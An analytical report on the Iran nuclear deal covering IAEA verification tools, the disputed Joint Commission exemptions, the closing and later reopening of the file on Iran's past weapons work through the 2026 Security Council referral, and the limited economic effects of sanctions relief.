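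The negotiators included the standard for verifying the Arak calandria in Iran's commitment. Iran had to fill the vessel's openings with concrete so that the agency could verify that it was "not usable for a future nuclear application". This was the easiest of the three steps to verify permanently, because nobody could quietly turn the ruined vessel back into a reactor core. Inspectors had to keep returning to the cascades and the store, since a cascade can be expanded and a store can be emptied.

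The report contains little beyond these confirmations. Albright and colleagues called it "essentially an item-by-item checklist" with few details about how Iran had complied. On uranium, for example, the agency confirmed that Iran had no more than 300 kilograms but did not give the amount. The pass-or-fail format suited the governments waiting to lift sanctions, because a table of quantities would have given opponents more to argue over. The format also meant outsiders could not check the agency's reasoning.

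### What the inspectors' tools can show

The newest tool was the online enrichment monitor, which the agency first used at Natanz in January 2016. It measures uranium gas as it flows through the pipes leaving the cascades. According to the IAEA, a gamma-ray detector measures the amount of U-235 in the pipe, while pressure and temperature sensors make it possible to work out the total amount of gas. The enrichment level is the first quantity divided by the second:

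enrichment level = mass of U-235 ÷ total mass of uranium

As an invented example, if a stretch of pipe held 100 grams of uranium and 3.5 grams of it were U-235, the enrichment level would be 3.5%, within the limit of 3.67%. Five grams of U-235 would mean 5%, which would breach the limit. The device measures continuously, so inspectors would not have to wait for a laboratory to analyse a sample, and Iran could not enrich to a higher level between visits without leaving a record.

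Inspectors also used older methods. By late 2017 they had placed around 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA*. Some seals reported their status electronically. Inspectors were spending about 3,000 days a year in the field in Iran, twice as many as in 2013, which comes to about eight inspectors on an average day. They lost much of this access starting in 2021.

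| Tool | What inspectors can learn | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | Whether anyone has opened a container or store | Whether the contents were right when they sealed it |
| Cameras | What happened in a room between visits | What happened out of view |
| Online enrichment monitor | How far a declared plant is enriching its gas | Whether another plant exists |
| Item counting and numbering | Whether every declared item is still there | Whether there are undeclared items |
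| Daily access to Natanz | Whether the plant matches its declared layout | What is happening at other sites |
| Environmental samples | Whether anyone has handled nuclear material at a site | Whether work without nuclear material took place there |

The tools cover some of one another's gaps. A seal on Hall B is useful only if someone has first counted the machines inside, and a camera helps explain a broken seal. Together, the tools made it hard to cheat at a declared plant. Hibbs and Persbo thought secretly diverting enough material from plants as small as Iran's would take years, if not decades. They expected a state in Iran's position to build secret facilities instead, and most of the tools in the table work only at places inspectors already know about.

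### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors distinguish between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it declared everything. Counting can establish that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete.

Iran had to declare its rotor tubes and bellows, which are centrifuge parts, before sanctions relief, for example, but checking the declared parts could not show whether Iran had others. Suppose Iran had declared 20,000 tubes (an invented number) and inspectors had found and numbered all of them. They would have got the same result if Iran had another 2,000 in a warehouse they didn't know about. On Implementation Day, Albright and colleagues wrote that the IAEA had not determined how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not tell whether the declaration covered every rotor. This criticism was correct,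 and the IAEA had not claimed otherwise.

The parties did more to control future production. The agency continuously monitored the declared equipment for making tubes and bellows. Two days before Implementation Day, the Joint Commission added rules on raw materials, in a decision reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017). Inspectors would check the specifications of materials for rotors, which Iran would then keep in dedicated stores under surveillance. Iran would normally make rotors only from those stores. These rules made it harder to build up a secret stock after January 2016, but they could not reveal one that already existed.

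To look for undeclared work, inspectors needed access to places Iran had not declared. If Iran refused, the deal's dispute process was meant to settle the question of access within 24 days. Hibbs and Persbo thought this was soon enough to detect work with uranium, because traces would remain. They were less confident that inspectors would detect a few unused centrifuges, which Iran could remove without leaving anything to sample, although intelligence agencies might notice the rush to move them.

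The agency treated the two questions separately in its later reports. In September 2016 it wrote that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, but that its evaluations "regarding the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" were still under way. According to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, the agency repeated this in November.

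Completeness would have been a poor condition for the first sanctions relief because it takes a long time to establish. In mid-2015, only 65 of the 126 states with an Additional Protocol in force had the Broader Conclusion, the agency's finding that everything nuclear in a country is declared and peaceful. Iran began applying its protocol only on Implementation Day. If its partners had insisted on completeness first, Iran would have waited years for relief, with no certainty of getting it. They accepted a correct declaration in January 2016 and left completeness to later inspections.

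### The exemptions dispute

On 1 September 2016, Albright and Stricker alleged in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* that Iran had not met every limit on Implementation Day. They wrote that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted some material and equipment beforehand, and cited a senior official who said that some facilities would have been out of compliance without the exemptions.

The alleged exemptions covered low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste, and traces of uranium enriched to nearly 20% left over in laboratories. They also covered 19 hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, that were larger than the deal's limit of six cubic meters. Iran used these to make medical isotopes, but large hot cells can also be used to separate small amounts of plutonium. The report also described a "loophole" that let Iran keep surplus heavy water in Oman,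 under its own control, until it found a buyer.

The State Department (2016) rejected the charge the same day. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said there had been "no loosening" of Iran's commitments and that Iran had never exceeded 300 kilograms of "usable" low-enriched uranium, meaning uranium it could enrich further. He added that the deal made the commission's work confidential and allowed larger hot cells with the commission's approval. Reporters read him the paragraph on the limit, which covers uranium gas "or the equivalent in other chemical forms" and does not contain the word "usable". Kirby would not say whether the commission had granted exemptions.

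The parties published the decisions that December. In a covering letter, the EU described them as "merely providing clarifications", according to the US broadcaster Voice of America (2016). The decisions confirmed most of what the Institute had reported.

| Date of decision | What the commission decided | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2015 | Iran could send unfinished fuel plates enriched to nearly 20% abroad and get them back in small lots | Iran had to irradiate all its fresh fuel for the Tehran reactor |
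| 6 January 2016 | Uranium in waste that counted as "unrecoverable" was not part of the 300-kilogram stockpile | Iran would store the waste under safeguards and build no plant to recover the uranium for 15 years |
| 6 January 2016 | Laboratory traces enriched to nearly 20% did not count either | The traces had to be at sites Iran had told the IAEA about |
| 14 January 2016 | Iran could keep using 19 oversized hot cells | The IAEA would verify their use |
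| 14 January 2016 | Iran could hold surplus heavy water abroad until it was sold | Iran had to move it before Implementation Day, and the IAEA would verify it |

The five entries differ in how far they departed from the deal. Kirby's position on the hot cells was well supported, since the text let the commission approve larger ones. The approved cells were much larger, though, ranging from about 9 to about 47 cubic metres, as calculated from the dimensions in the decision of the Joint Commission (2016). The first decision in the table made one condition stricter, because the deal had not required Iran to irradiate its fuel.

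The waste decision is harder to defend as a clarification. The deal counted enriched uranium in any chemical form, and the commission stopped counting some of it ten days before the IAEA reported. Nobody has published the exact amount. *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, by Albright and Stricker, cites a former IAEA safeguards official's estimate that it could exceed 100 kilograms. The full 300 kilograms would yield about a quarter of the material for one bomb, so another 100 would add about a twelfth, and Iran would first have to recover it from sludge and filters. Albright and Stricker replied that a government rushing to build a bomb might make that effort, and that it would be harder to refuse Iran the next exemption.

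Iran did ask for more exemptions. Some enriched uranium was stuck in the pipes of its powder plant at Esfahan, and in January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) agreed to leave it out of the stockpile as well. This time Iran had to run depleted uranium through the equipment until the uranium that came out was no more enriched than natural uranium, and the IAEA had to verify the result. The 2016 decision required no such measurement for waste and relied on the word "unrecoverable".

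Keeping the concessions secret did more damage than the uranium could have. Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, allowed that the concessions might be minor and justifiable, but argued that hiding them made them look suspicious. The secrecy also weakened the separation between the inspectors and the governments. When the IAEA confirmed in January that Iran's stockpile was under 300 kilograms, it did not mention that the parties had just changed what counted toward it. The finding was accurate under the new definition, but anyone who had only the public text would have misunderstood it.

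The parties had a reasonable motive, since delaying the whole exchange over contaminated sludge would have been out of proportion to the danger, and Iran had already shipped out about 11 tonnes of enriched material. They could have avoided most of the trouble by writing an allowance for waste into the deal in July 2015, or by publishing the decisions in January and having the IAEA cite them. Because they changed a condition in private just before the deadline, they had to defend a small concession as though it were a large one.

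### Compliance in 2016

Iran stayed within most of its limits during the first year. The IAEA confirmed in its quarterly reports that Iran had not enriched above 3.67%, had kept nuclear material out of Fordow and had left the surplus centrifuges under monitoring. The exception was heavy water, where Iran exceeded its 130-tonne limit.

On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured Iran's stock of heavy water at 130.9 tonnes, 0.7% over the limit. Inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export a few days earlier, and that shipment left Iran by 24 February, which brought the stock back under the limit. Later that year the United States bought 32 tonnes for $8.6 million, according to Rauf. The US energy secretary said the purchase would show other buyers that Iran's heavy water was good. Albright and Stricker objected that it gave Iran a financial reason to keep overproducing.

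The second overrun was smaller but harder to excuse. The stock rose from 126.5 tonnes on 30 August to 130.1 on 8 November, so Iran could have foreseen that it would exceed the limit. Amano had also raised the matter with Iran on 2 November. Iran told the agency on 9 November that it planned to export five tonnes, and later that month it reportedly sent 11 tonnes to Oman. A State Department spokesman said Iran had made no effort to hide the excess.

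Neither overrun brought Iran closer to a bomb, since it had no working reactor that needed the heavy water. But the overruns showed that the monitoring could detect a breach of less than a tenth of one percent. Outsiders knew about them because the IAEA published the heavy-water figures, but it did not do the same for enriched uranium, the more dangerous material. Bauer and Clawson complained that the agency had stopped reporting monthly production and stockpile size, which readers could follow under the interim agreement.

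## Closing the file on past weapons work

In January 2016 inspectors could confirm that Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium, but they did not have a full account of the weapons programme that US intelligence agencies thought it had halted in 2003. The parties had to decide whether Iran must account for past violations before they gave it sanctions relief for present restraint. A government that insists on a full account before granting relief learns what to watch for and shows other states that violations have consequences. But it may wait for years, because the other side has strong reasons to keep denying the violations. The IAEA, which had been investigating Iran's nuclear history since 2003, called the suspected weapons work "possible military dimensions" (PMD).

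### From the 2011 annex to the Road-map

In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence in an annex covering twelve areas, including detonators, high explosives, computer models of a bomb, and a new spherical payload for Iran's Shahab 3 missile. The evidence came from member states, the agency's own work and Iran, and the agency judged it "overall, credible". It indicated that Iran had run a structured programme until the end of 2003, much of it under a project called the AMAD Plan, and that some work might have continued. Iran denied ever having had such a programme.

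The two sides then made little progress, as the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) recounts. They held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without a concrete result. In November 2013 they signed a framework for working through the issues in steps, and they went on to agree on 18 practical measures. Only three of these concerned weapons work, and Iran had completed one of the three by July 2015.

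On 14 July 2015, the day the parties concluded the nuclear deal, Amano and Salehi signed a separate Road-map that gave them five months to deal with all the remaining issues in the annex.

| Deadline in 2015 | Step | Date completed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Iran gives the IAEA written explanations | 15 August |
| 15 September | The IAEA reviews them and sends questions | 8 September |
| 15 October | Meetings, visits and other activities end | 15 October |
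| 15 December | Amano gives the Board a final assessment | 2 December |

Each deadline in the Road-map was for an activity. It aimed at "resolving" all the issues, but Amano and Salehi did not define what would count as resolving one. That August, Hibbs and Persbo warned that the deal did not specify what would happen if the issues were still unresolved on 15 December. On 15 October, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, was already arguing that the agency could close the dossier "once and for all", according to Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015).

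### The visit to Parchin

The most disputed part of the Road-map was a visit to Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA had information, including satellite images, that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder seemed to be a chamber designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapons designers can use such a chamber for hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives squeeze a dummy bomb core while instruments record whether it collapses evenly.

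The agency first asked to see the building in February 2012. Satellite images from the following years appeared to show shrouds over it, large amounts of liquid running out of it, and new sections of wall and roof. Iran also demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

Amano and his head of safeguards finally went inside on 20 September 2015. They found no chamber, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment. Critics objected that Iranian staff rather than inspectors had collected the samples. The IAEA wrote that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had then kept custody of them.

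Iran had said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratory found none of the compounds that would have indicated long-term storage. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Refurbishment might have removed traces of any past use, so the samples weakened Iran's account without proving the agency's suspicion. New satellite images supported the earlier evidence of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that Iran's activities since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened at Parchin.

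### The final assessment and the Board's decision

Amano's assessment of 2 December 2015 divided Iran's history into three periods.

| Period | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|
| To the end of 2003 | Iran carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort |
| After 2003, up to 2009 | Some activities took place, but not as part of a coordinated effort. Iran did computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009, as it had before 2004 |
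| After 2009 | The agency had no credible indications of such activities |

The agency also judged that Iran had done no more than conduct studies and gain some of the technical skills needed for a bomb. It had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work, and no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond activities Iran had declared after the fact.

Iran gave the IAEA little help with much of this. In four of the twelve areas, the agency had received little or nothing new since 2011. Iran refused to discuss some metalworking and explosives modelling, and said the modelling had conventional military uses. It said its fast-acting detonators were a safety measure after a series of accidents, but the agency found that the first five accidents on Iran's list did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran did confirm much of what the agency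 knew about the organisations involved, but denied that they had worked together on a bomb.

The Board of Governors closed the file on 15 December with a resolution, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). In it, the Board "notes" Amano's assessment without saying whether Iran's answers were adequate. It also notes that Iran and the agency had carried out all the Road-map's activities on schedule, and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board decided that its twelve earlier resolutions on Iran would end, but only once the agency had verified the nuclear steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11. It preserved the agency's right to investigate and asked Amano to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern.

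### Conditions in both directions

Annex V scheduled cooperation on past issues for Adoption Day, so Iran's partners could insist that the process be finished but had no legal ground for withholding relief if Iran's answers were poor. Diplomats indicated in July that the IAEA's report would come before sanctions relief, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and UN Watchdog Agree on Roadmap* (2015).

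Khamenei then approved the deal in a letter to Rouhani on 21 October 2015, but wrote that work on the Arak reactor and the exchange of enriched uranium could start only after the IAEA had announced the end of the PMD issues. Reuters (2015) reported this the same day, and translations in The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal* and by Critical Threats (2015), a US research project, confirm it.

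The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group critical of the deal, argued in a policy brief that Khamenei had challenged the agreed timetable, since Iran was supposed to begin both tasks after Adoption Day (FDD, 2015). The charge is only partly fair, because Annex V set no deadline for either task, and by waiting Iran mainly postponed its own sanctions relief. But the letter also put pressure on the Board, whose members could expect Iran's enriched uranium to stay in the country until they closed the file. Iran had warned that it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless they did, according to AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015).

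Iran seems to have meant it, since the uranium left for Russia on 28 December, 13 days after the Board's vote, and workers finished filling the Arak core with concrete in January. Khamenei's other demands were more flexible. He had written that the exchange must be gradual and take place on "numerous occasions", but the material left on a single ship.

Iran took its nuclear steps before it got sanctions relief, but it got something else it wanted before it had taken them all. It kept its uranium until the Board had ended an inquiry that Iran had wanted closed for years.

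### The argument over closing the file

Supporters of closing the file could argue that Iran was never going to admit to past weapons work. An admission would have contradicted years of official denials, conceded that Iran had broken its treaty obligations, and given the deal's opponents in Washington new arguments against it. It would also have told the US government little about whether the programme had existed, since its intelligence agencies already thought it had. Knowing what Iran was doing in 2016 was more urgent, and inspectors would have better tools for that once Iran began applying the Additional Protocol.

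Hibbs and Persbo had warned that the IAEA would damage its credibility if it called the matter resolved without a convincing assessment, and that Iran might refuse to go on with the deal if the IAEA reported frankly. The IAEA and its Board avoided both problems by dividing the task. Amano's staff wrote that Iran's past weapons work had been a coordinated effort, which Iran denied, and the Board closed the file because the schedule was complete, so neither had to call Iran's answers satisfactory.

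Critics thought inspectors needed a baseline. Knowing who did the earlier weapons work, where they worked, and what became of their equipment and material helps inspectors tell whether the work has resumed. Without that knowledge, inspectors face the problem of completeness again, this time about the past. The Institute for Science and International Security said that "Iran's cooperation was certainly not sufficient to close the overall PMD file" (quoted in Murphy and Nasralla, 2015, *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*).

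The timing weakened the baseline further. The Additional Protocol did not apply during the five months of the Road-map, as Hibbs and Persbo pointed out, so inspectors had to rely on Iran's older safeguards agreement and whatever else Iran chose to allow. The agency gained stronger powers to investigate a month after the Board closed the inquiry.

Closing the file could also lead other states to conclude that they only had to attend the meetings to have their own files closed. The Board closed Iran's file on the planned date even though Iran had altered the Parchin site, declined to discuss some subjects and given explanations that did not fit the evidence.

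### What came out after 2018

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of documents on the AMAD Plan from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA now has the whole archive, and that Iran began building the Fordow plant under the AMAD Plan expressly to make weapon-grade uranium. If they are right about Fordow, the deal let Iran keep centrifuges in a plant whose original purpose it had never admitted. A full account in 2015 would have made that harder for the other parties to defend, although the ban on uranium at the site would still have protected them.

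After evaluating new information in 2018 and 2019, the agency asked Iran about four undeclared sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each. The table gives the agency's May 2025 conclusions for each site, based on the account by Albright and colleagues.

| Site | Past use, in the IAEA's assessment | What Iran did to the site |
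|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Made neutron sources, which start a bomb's chain reaction, from natural uranium in 2003 | Cleared it in 2003 and 2004, too thoroughly for sampling |
| Marivan | Ran explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems | Cleared it between 2019 and 2021 and demolished the control bunker |
| Varamin | Housed a pilot plant for uranium conversion, set up in 1997 | Cleared it by 2004 |
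| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | Emptied it in 2018 and 2019 |

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), issued in May, re-examined Iran's past nuclear work. Its opening states that the Board had asked for an updated assessment of undeclared material connected with "past and present outstanding issues", the phrase Amano and Salehi had used in the Road-map. The agency concluded that three of the sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran disputed the report, and its mission to the UN in Vienna blamed sabotage for the contamination in *Communication from the Permanent Mission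 of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The new findings fit the dates in the 2015 assessment but weaken some of its reassuring conclusions. In 2015 the agency had seen no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted, yet Varamin had been a secret conversion plant. Iran told inspectors in September 2015 that it had done no work on hemispherical explosive systems, but the agency now thought Iran had tested four at full scale. Given those tests, the 2015 judgement that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills looks too mild.

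The agency also changed its mind about some uranium metal from experiments at a Tehran laboratory in the 1990s. In 2015 it attributed a discrepancy of several kilograms to measurement uncertainty, but in 2025 it counted some of the material as missing. Albright and colleagues mention about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal from those experiments, which would contain about 70 grams of U-235, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs. The missing metal is worrying mainly because it shows that Iran's declarations were incomplete.

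The critics were therefore right about the baseline. During the Road-map, the Board's vote and Implementation Day, Iran was keeping material or equipment from the old programme in a Tehran warehouse that inspectors had never visited. The agency used its powers under the Additional Protocol to take samples in 2019 and 2020, so the supporters were right about the tools, but it could have started in 2016. Albright and colleagues write that the agency paused its investigation from 2015 to 2018, and the archive probably supplied some of the leads when the investigation resumed.

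Closing the file does not seem to have hidden an active bomb programme. In May 2025 the agency also reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses. By then, the greater danger was the uranium Iran had enriched openly.

The evidence on whether the Board's decision set a precedent is mixed. Iran cleared two more sites after 2018, but it had done the same at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and at Parchin from 2012, so the practice began before the decision. However, Iran had faced few consequences for it in 2015 and had no new reason to stop.

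The partners could have lifted sanctions in return for the verified nuclear steps and left the historical questions open. The Board could have moved those questions to its upcoming agenda item on verifying the deal. Given Khamenei's letter, Iran might then have kept its uranium in the country, which would have been a much larger loss than an incomplete history. If Iran would not have given way, closing the file was the better choice.

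### The non-compliance finding and the 2026 referral

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The Board was judging how Iran had responded to the investigation, not the weapons work itself. It put off the report to the Security Council that the IAEA's statute requires after such a finding. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

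In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board "recalls" the previous year's finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the problem. The Board adopted the resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The text contradicts accounts that date the finding to June 2026, such as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which attributes the finding to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

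Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the supposed violations resulted from the US and Israeli attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain why inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, but they cannot explain a finding that the Board made before the attacks began.

According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board let five meetings pass before it reported the finding. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send the case to the Security Council; China, Russia and Niger voted against. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board had last reported Iran to the Council 20 years earlier. That referral, in 2006, led to the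 UN sanctions that the JCPOA later lifted. The new referral brings no sanctions by itself, and Russia and China can veto any that other Council members propose.

In another statement to the same meeting, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments argued that no state should be free to "stonewall the IAEA", echoing critics' warnings from 2015. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, again Iran's ambassador, defended Iran by accusing the sponsors of "selective amnesia" for overlooking the 2015 assessment and the Board's decision to close the file.

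It is a weak legal defence, because the Board kept the agency's right to investigate when it closed the file, and its 2025 finding concerned Iran's conduct from 2019 onwards. But Iran would not have had the argument if the Board had only suspended the inquiry. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News later that month that Iran was willing to accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

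## Checking that the sanctions relief arrived

After January 2016 the IAEA reported every three months on whether Iran was keeping its side of the deal, but nobody was assigned to report whether Iran was receiving the promised benefits. Checking this would have been harder than counting centrifuges, because "relief" could mean the sanctions governments lifted, the prosperity Iranians expected, or the money and goods that reached Iran's economy. These three turned out very differently between January 2016 and May 2018, when the United States left the deal.

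### What governments lifted and what Iranians expected

The legal relief was broad. The EU ended its energy, banking, shipping and insurance restrictions, and SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks. Japan and South Korea, which had sharply cut their purchases of Iranian oil, lifted almost all of their sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018). The EU kept its bans on selling Iran arms and missile technology, and its travel bans on 87 Iranians over human rights.

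The United States kept its embargo. Gibson Dunn's client alert *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) notes that the deal is commonly, but wrongly, thought to have ended it. The Quincy Institute's *The Economic Dimensions of a Better Iran Deal* points out that a note in the deal's sanctions annex said US persons would still be "generally prohibited" from the kinds of business the deal opened to everyone else. Iran's negotiators accepted that note.

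But the parties had also given Iranians reasons to expect more. In the main text of the deal, the United States promised its best efforts to prevent interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions. Rouhani had told the public that all financial sanctions would be lifted. *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2016), an earlier edition of the same congressional report, reported in May 2016 that Iran could now freely export crude oil and access its money abroad. It was right about the oil but only partly right about the money. By 2018 the Congressional Research Service judged that the economy had rebounded, though "perhaps not to the extent that Iranians expected". Some observers thought this disappointment had contributed to the protests that broke out across Iran in December 2017.

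### Oil recovered quickly and investment did not

The best single record of the results is the International Monetary Fund's regular review of Iran's economy, *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). Iran's fiscal year ends on 20 March, so 2015/16 includes only the first two months of relief.

| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the whole economy | −1.6% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
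| Growth of the oil sector | 7.2% | 61.6% | 5.2% |
| Growth of everything else | −3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | 1.45 million | 2.15 million | 2.46 million |
| Oil and gas export earnings | $26.9 billion | $49.8 billion | $63.7 billion |
| Foreign direct and equity investment | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Central bank's foreign reserves | $128.4 billion | $120.7 billion | $111.7 billion |

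Oil explains most of the jump in 2016/17. The three growth rates for that year are consistent only if oil made up about 16% of the economy, so it supplied nearly ten of the 12.5 percentage points of growth. Iran already had the wells and the customers, so it could raise exports without new construction. Trade with Europe also revived, and Iran's exports to the EU rose by 344% in 2016, though from a very low base.

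The rest of the economy grew slowly at first, and unemployment rose from 11.0% to 12.4% in the first full year of relief. Iran was also recovering from the sanctions themselves, which US Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said in 2015 had left its economy 15 to 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Foreign investors signed many more agreements than they funded. The Iranian government's approvals of foreign projects rose almost fivefold in 2016, but actual foreign investment stayed at or below half a percent of GDP. Such projects take a long time to start, as Iran's representative on the IMF board explained, but IMF staff also blamed growing uncertainty.

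The gas contract with Total, a French oil company, shows how large the gap could be. In July 2017 Total signed a deal worth nearly $5 billion to develop part of South Pars, a huge offshore gas field, with a Chinese and an Iranian partner. When the United States withdrew ten months later, Total said it had spent less than €40 million on the project and that American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing. It left Iran that summer.

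Aircraft followed a similar pattern. Iran agreed to buy more than 200 airliners, including 80 from Boeing valued at $16.6 billion, according to the Quincy Institute. By the time US sanctions began to return in August 2018, Iran's national airline had received three Airbus jets and 13 turboprops from ATR, a smaller European manufacturer, but nothing from Boeing. The manufacturers would have spread such large orders over many years anyway, so 16 aircraft in 30 months is less of a failure than it sounds, though passengers were still flying in one of the world's oldest fleets.

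Even the oil figures overstate what Iran received, because Iran found it easier to sell oil than to collect the money. The IMF recorded about $41 billion of net new trade credit over the two years after March 2016, equal to more than a third of the value of Iran's oil and gas exports over the same period. Some of this would have been ordinary credit to customers, but IMF staff attributed the rise to Iran's difficulty in bringing its earnings home from some trading partners. That difficulty also helps explain why the central bank's reserves fell even though Iran exported more than it imported.

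### How much frozen money Iran could use

Estimates of Iran's frozen money abroad varied by a factor of four. Fortune (2015) reported that President Obama first put it at about $100 billion and later at $50 to $60 billion. The day after the deal, the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said about $30 billion would become usable. Two days later a leading member of parliament said $130 billion, according to Al-Monitor (2015). Later accounts still disagree. The Iran Primer states that Iran regained access to more than $100 billion, while the Quincy Institute states that Iran's partners released $50 to $56 billion. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017) states that Iran had received about $30 billion.

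Most of these people were counting different things. The table compares Lew's testimony to a House committee, reported by The Washington Times (2016), with Seif's breakdown on Iranian state television, reported in *Iran Accounts for $86 Billion Unblocked under JCPOA* (Uskowi on Iran, 2015).

| | Lew | Seif |
|---|---|---|
| Total held abroad | $115 billion | $86 billion |
| Committed to China | Over $20 billion | $22 billion |
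| Tied up in bad loans or oil projects | "Tens of billions" | $35 billion |
| Usable after relief | $56 billion | $29 billion |

Both men made the same kind of subtraction, which is missing from the higher public figures. The remaining gap between $56 billion and $29 billion is harder to explain. Part of it may be the $10 to $15 billion that belonged to Iran's commercial banks, since Seif counted only central bank and government money.

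The word "frozen" added to the confusion. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's 'Frozen' Assets*, the economist Patrick Clawson pointed out that only about $2 billion, held in the United States, was frozen in the strict sense. At least $50 billion was in the central banks of countries that bought Iranian oil, such as China, India, Japan and South Korea. Iran could already spend much of that money on goods from the country that held it, and sanctions relief was supposed to let Iran spend it anywhere.

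Freeing the money would also add almost nothing to the Iranian government's budget. The national oil company had earned the dollars and sold them to the central bank for rials, which the government had long since counted as revenue. Access to the dollars would make it easier to pay for imports and steady the currency. But Iranians who heard "$100 billion" and expected new roads or higher salaries were bound to be disappointed, even if every dollar had become usable.

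### Why a bank would refuse a legal sale

Iran needed large foreign banks to use its money, attract investors or buy aircraft, but most of these banks avoided Iranian business. A hypothetical sale shows why. A German company wants to sell €10 million of pumps to an Iranian food producer and asks a big European bank to guarantee the payment. EU law allows the sale, and the United States has lifted its secondary sanctions on this kind of trade.

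The bank first has to choose a currency. Banks in different countries normally settle dollar payments through an American bank in New York, but US primary sanctions forbid the American bank to handle this one. The German company can ask for euros instead, but its customer may have earned its money in dollars. The IMF found that the ban on clearing dollar payments limited Iran's access to its oil earnings for the same reason.

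The bank then has to keep its American staff out of the deal. Under US rules, a US citizen may not approve, finance or guarantee a foreigner's transaction with Iran that would be illegal for an American. A manager in Frankfurt with a US passport therefore can't approve the guarantee, and neither can anyone in the bank's New York branch.

The bank next has to check the customer. A foreign bank that dealt with anyone still on the US blacklist could lose access to the American financial system. Many of the Iranian names on the list belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests. The food producer is not on the list, but the Guards may own part of it through other companies. Iranian company records often did not reveal the real owner, so the bank would have to pay investigators and might still not know who owned the company.

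The customer's own bank is another worry. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, had Iran on its blacklist. In June 2016, the FATF suspended its call for countermeasures for a year while Iran worked through a list of reforms. Iran's banks were also weak. About 12% of their loans had gone bad, and the state-owned banks, on average, had debts larger than their assets.

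The bank's lawyers would also remember BNP Paribas. In 2014 that French bank pleaded guilty in the United States to moving money through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

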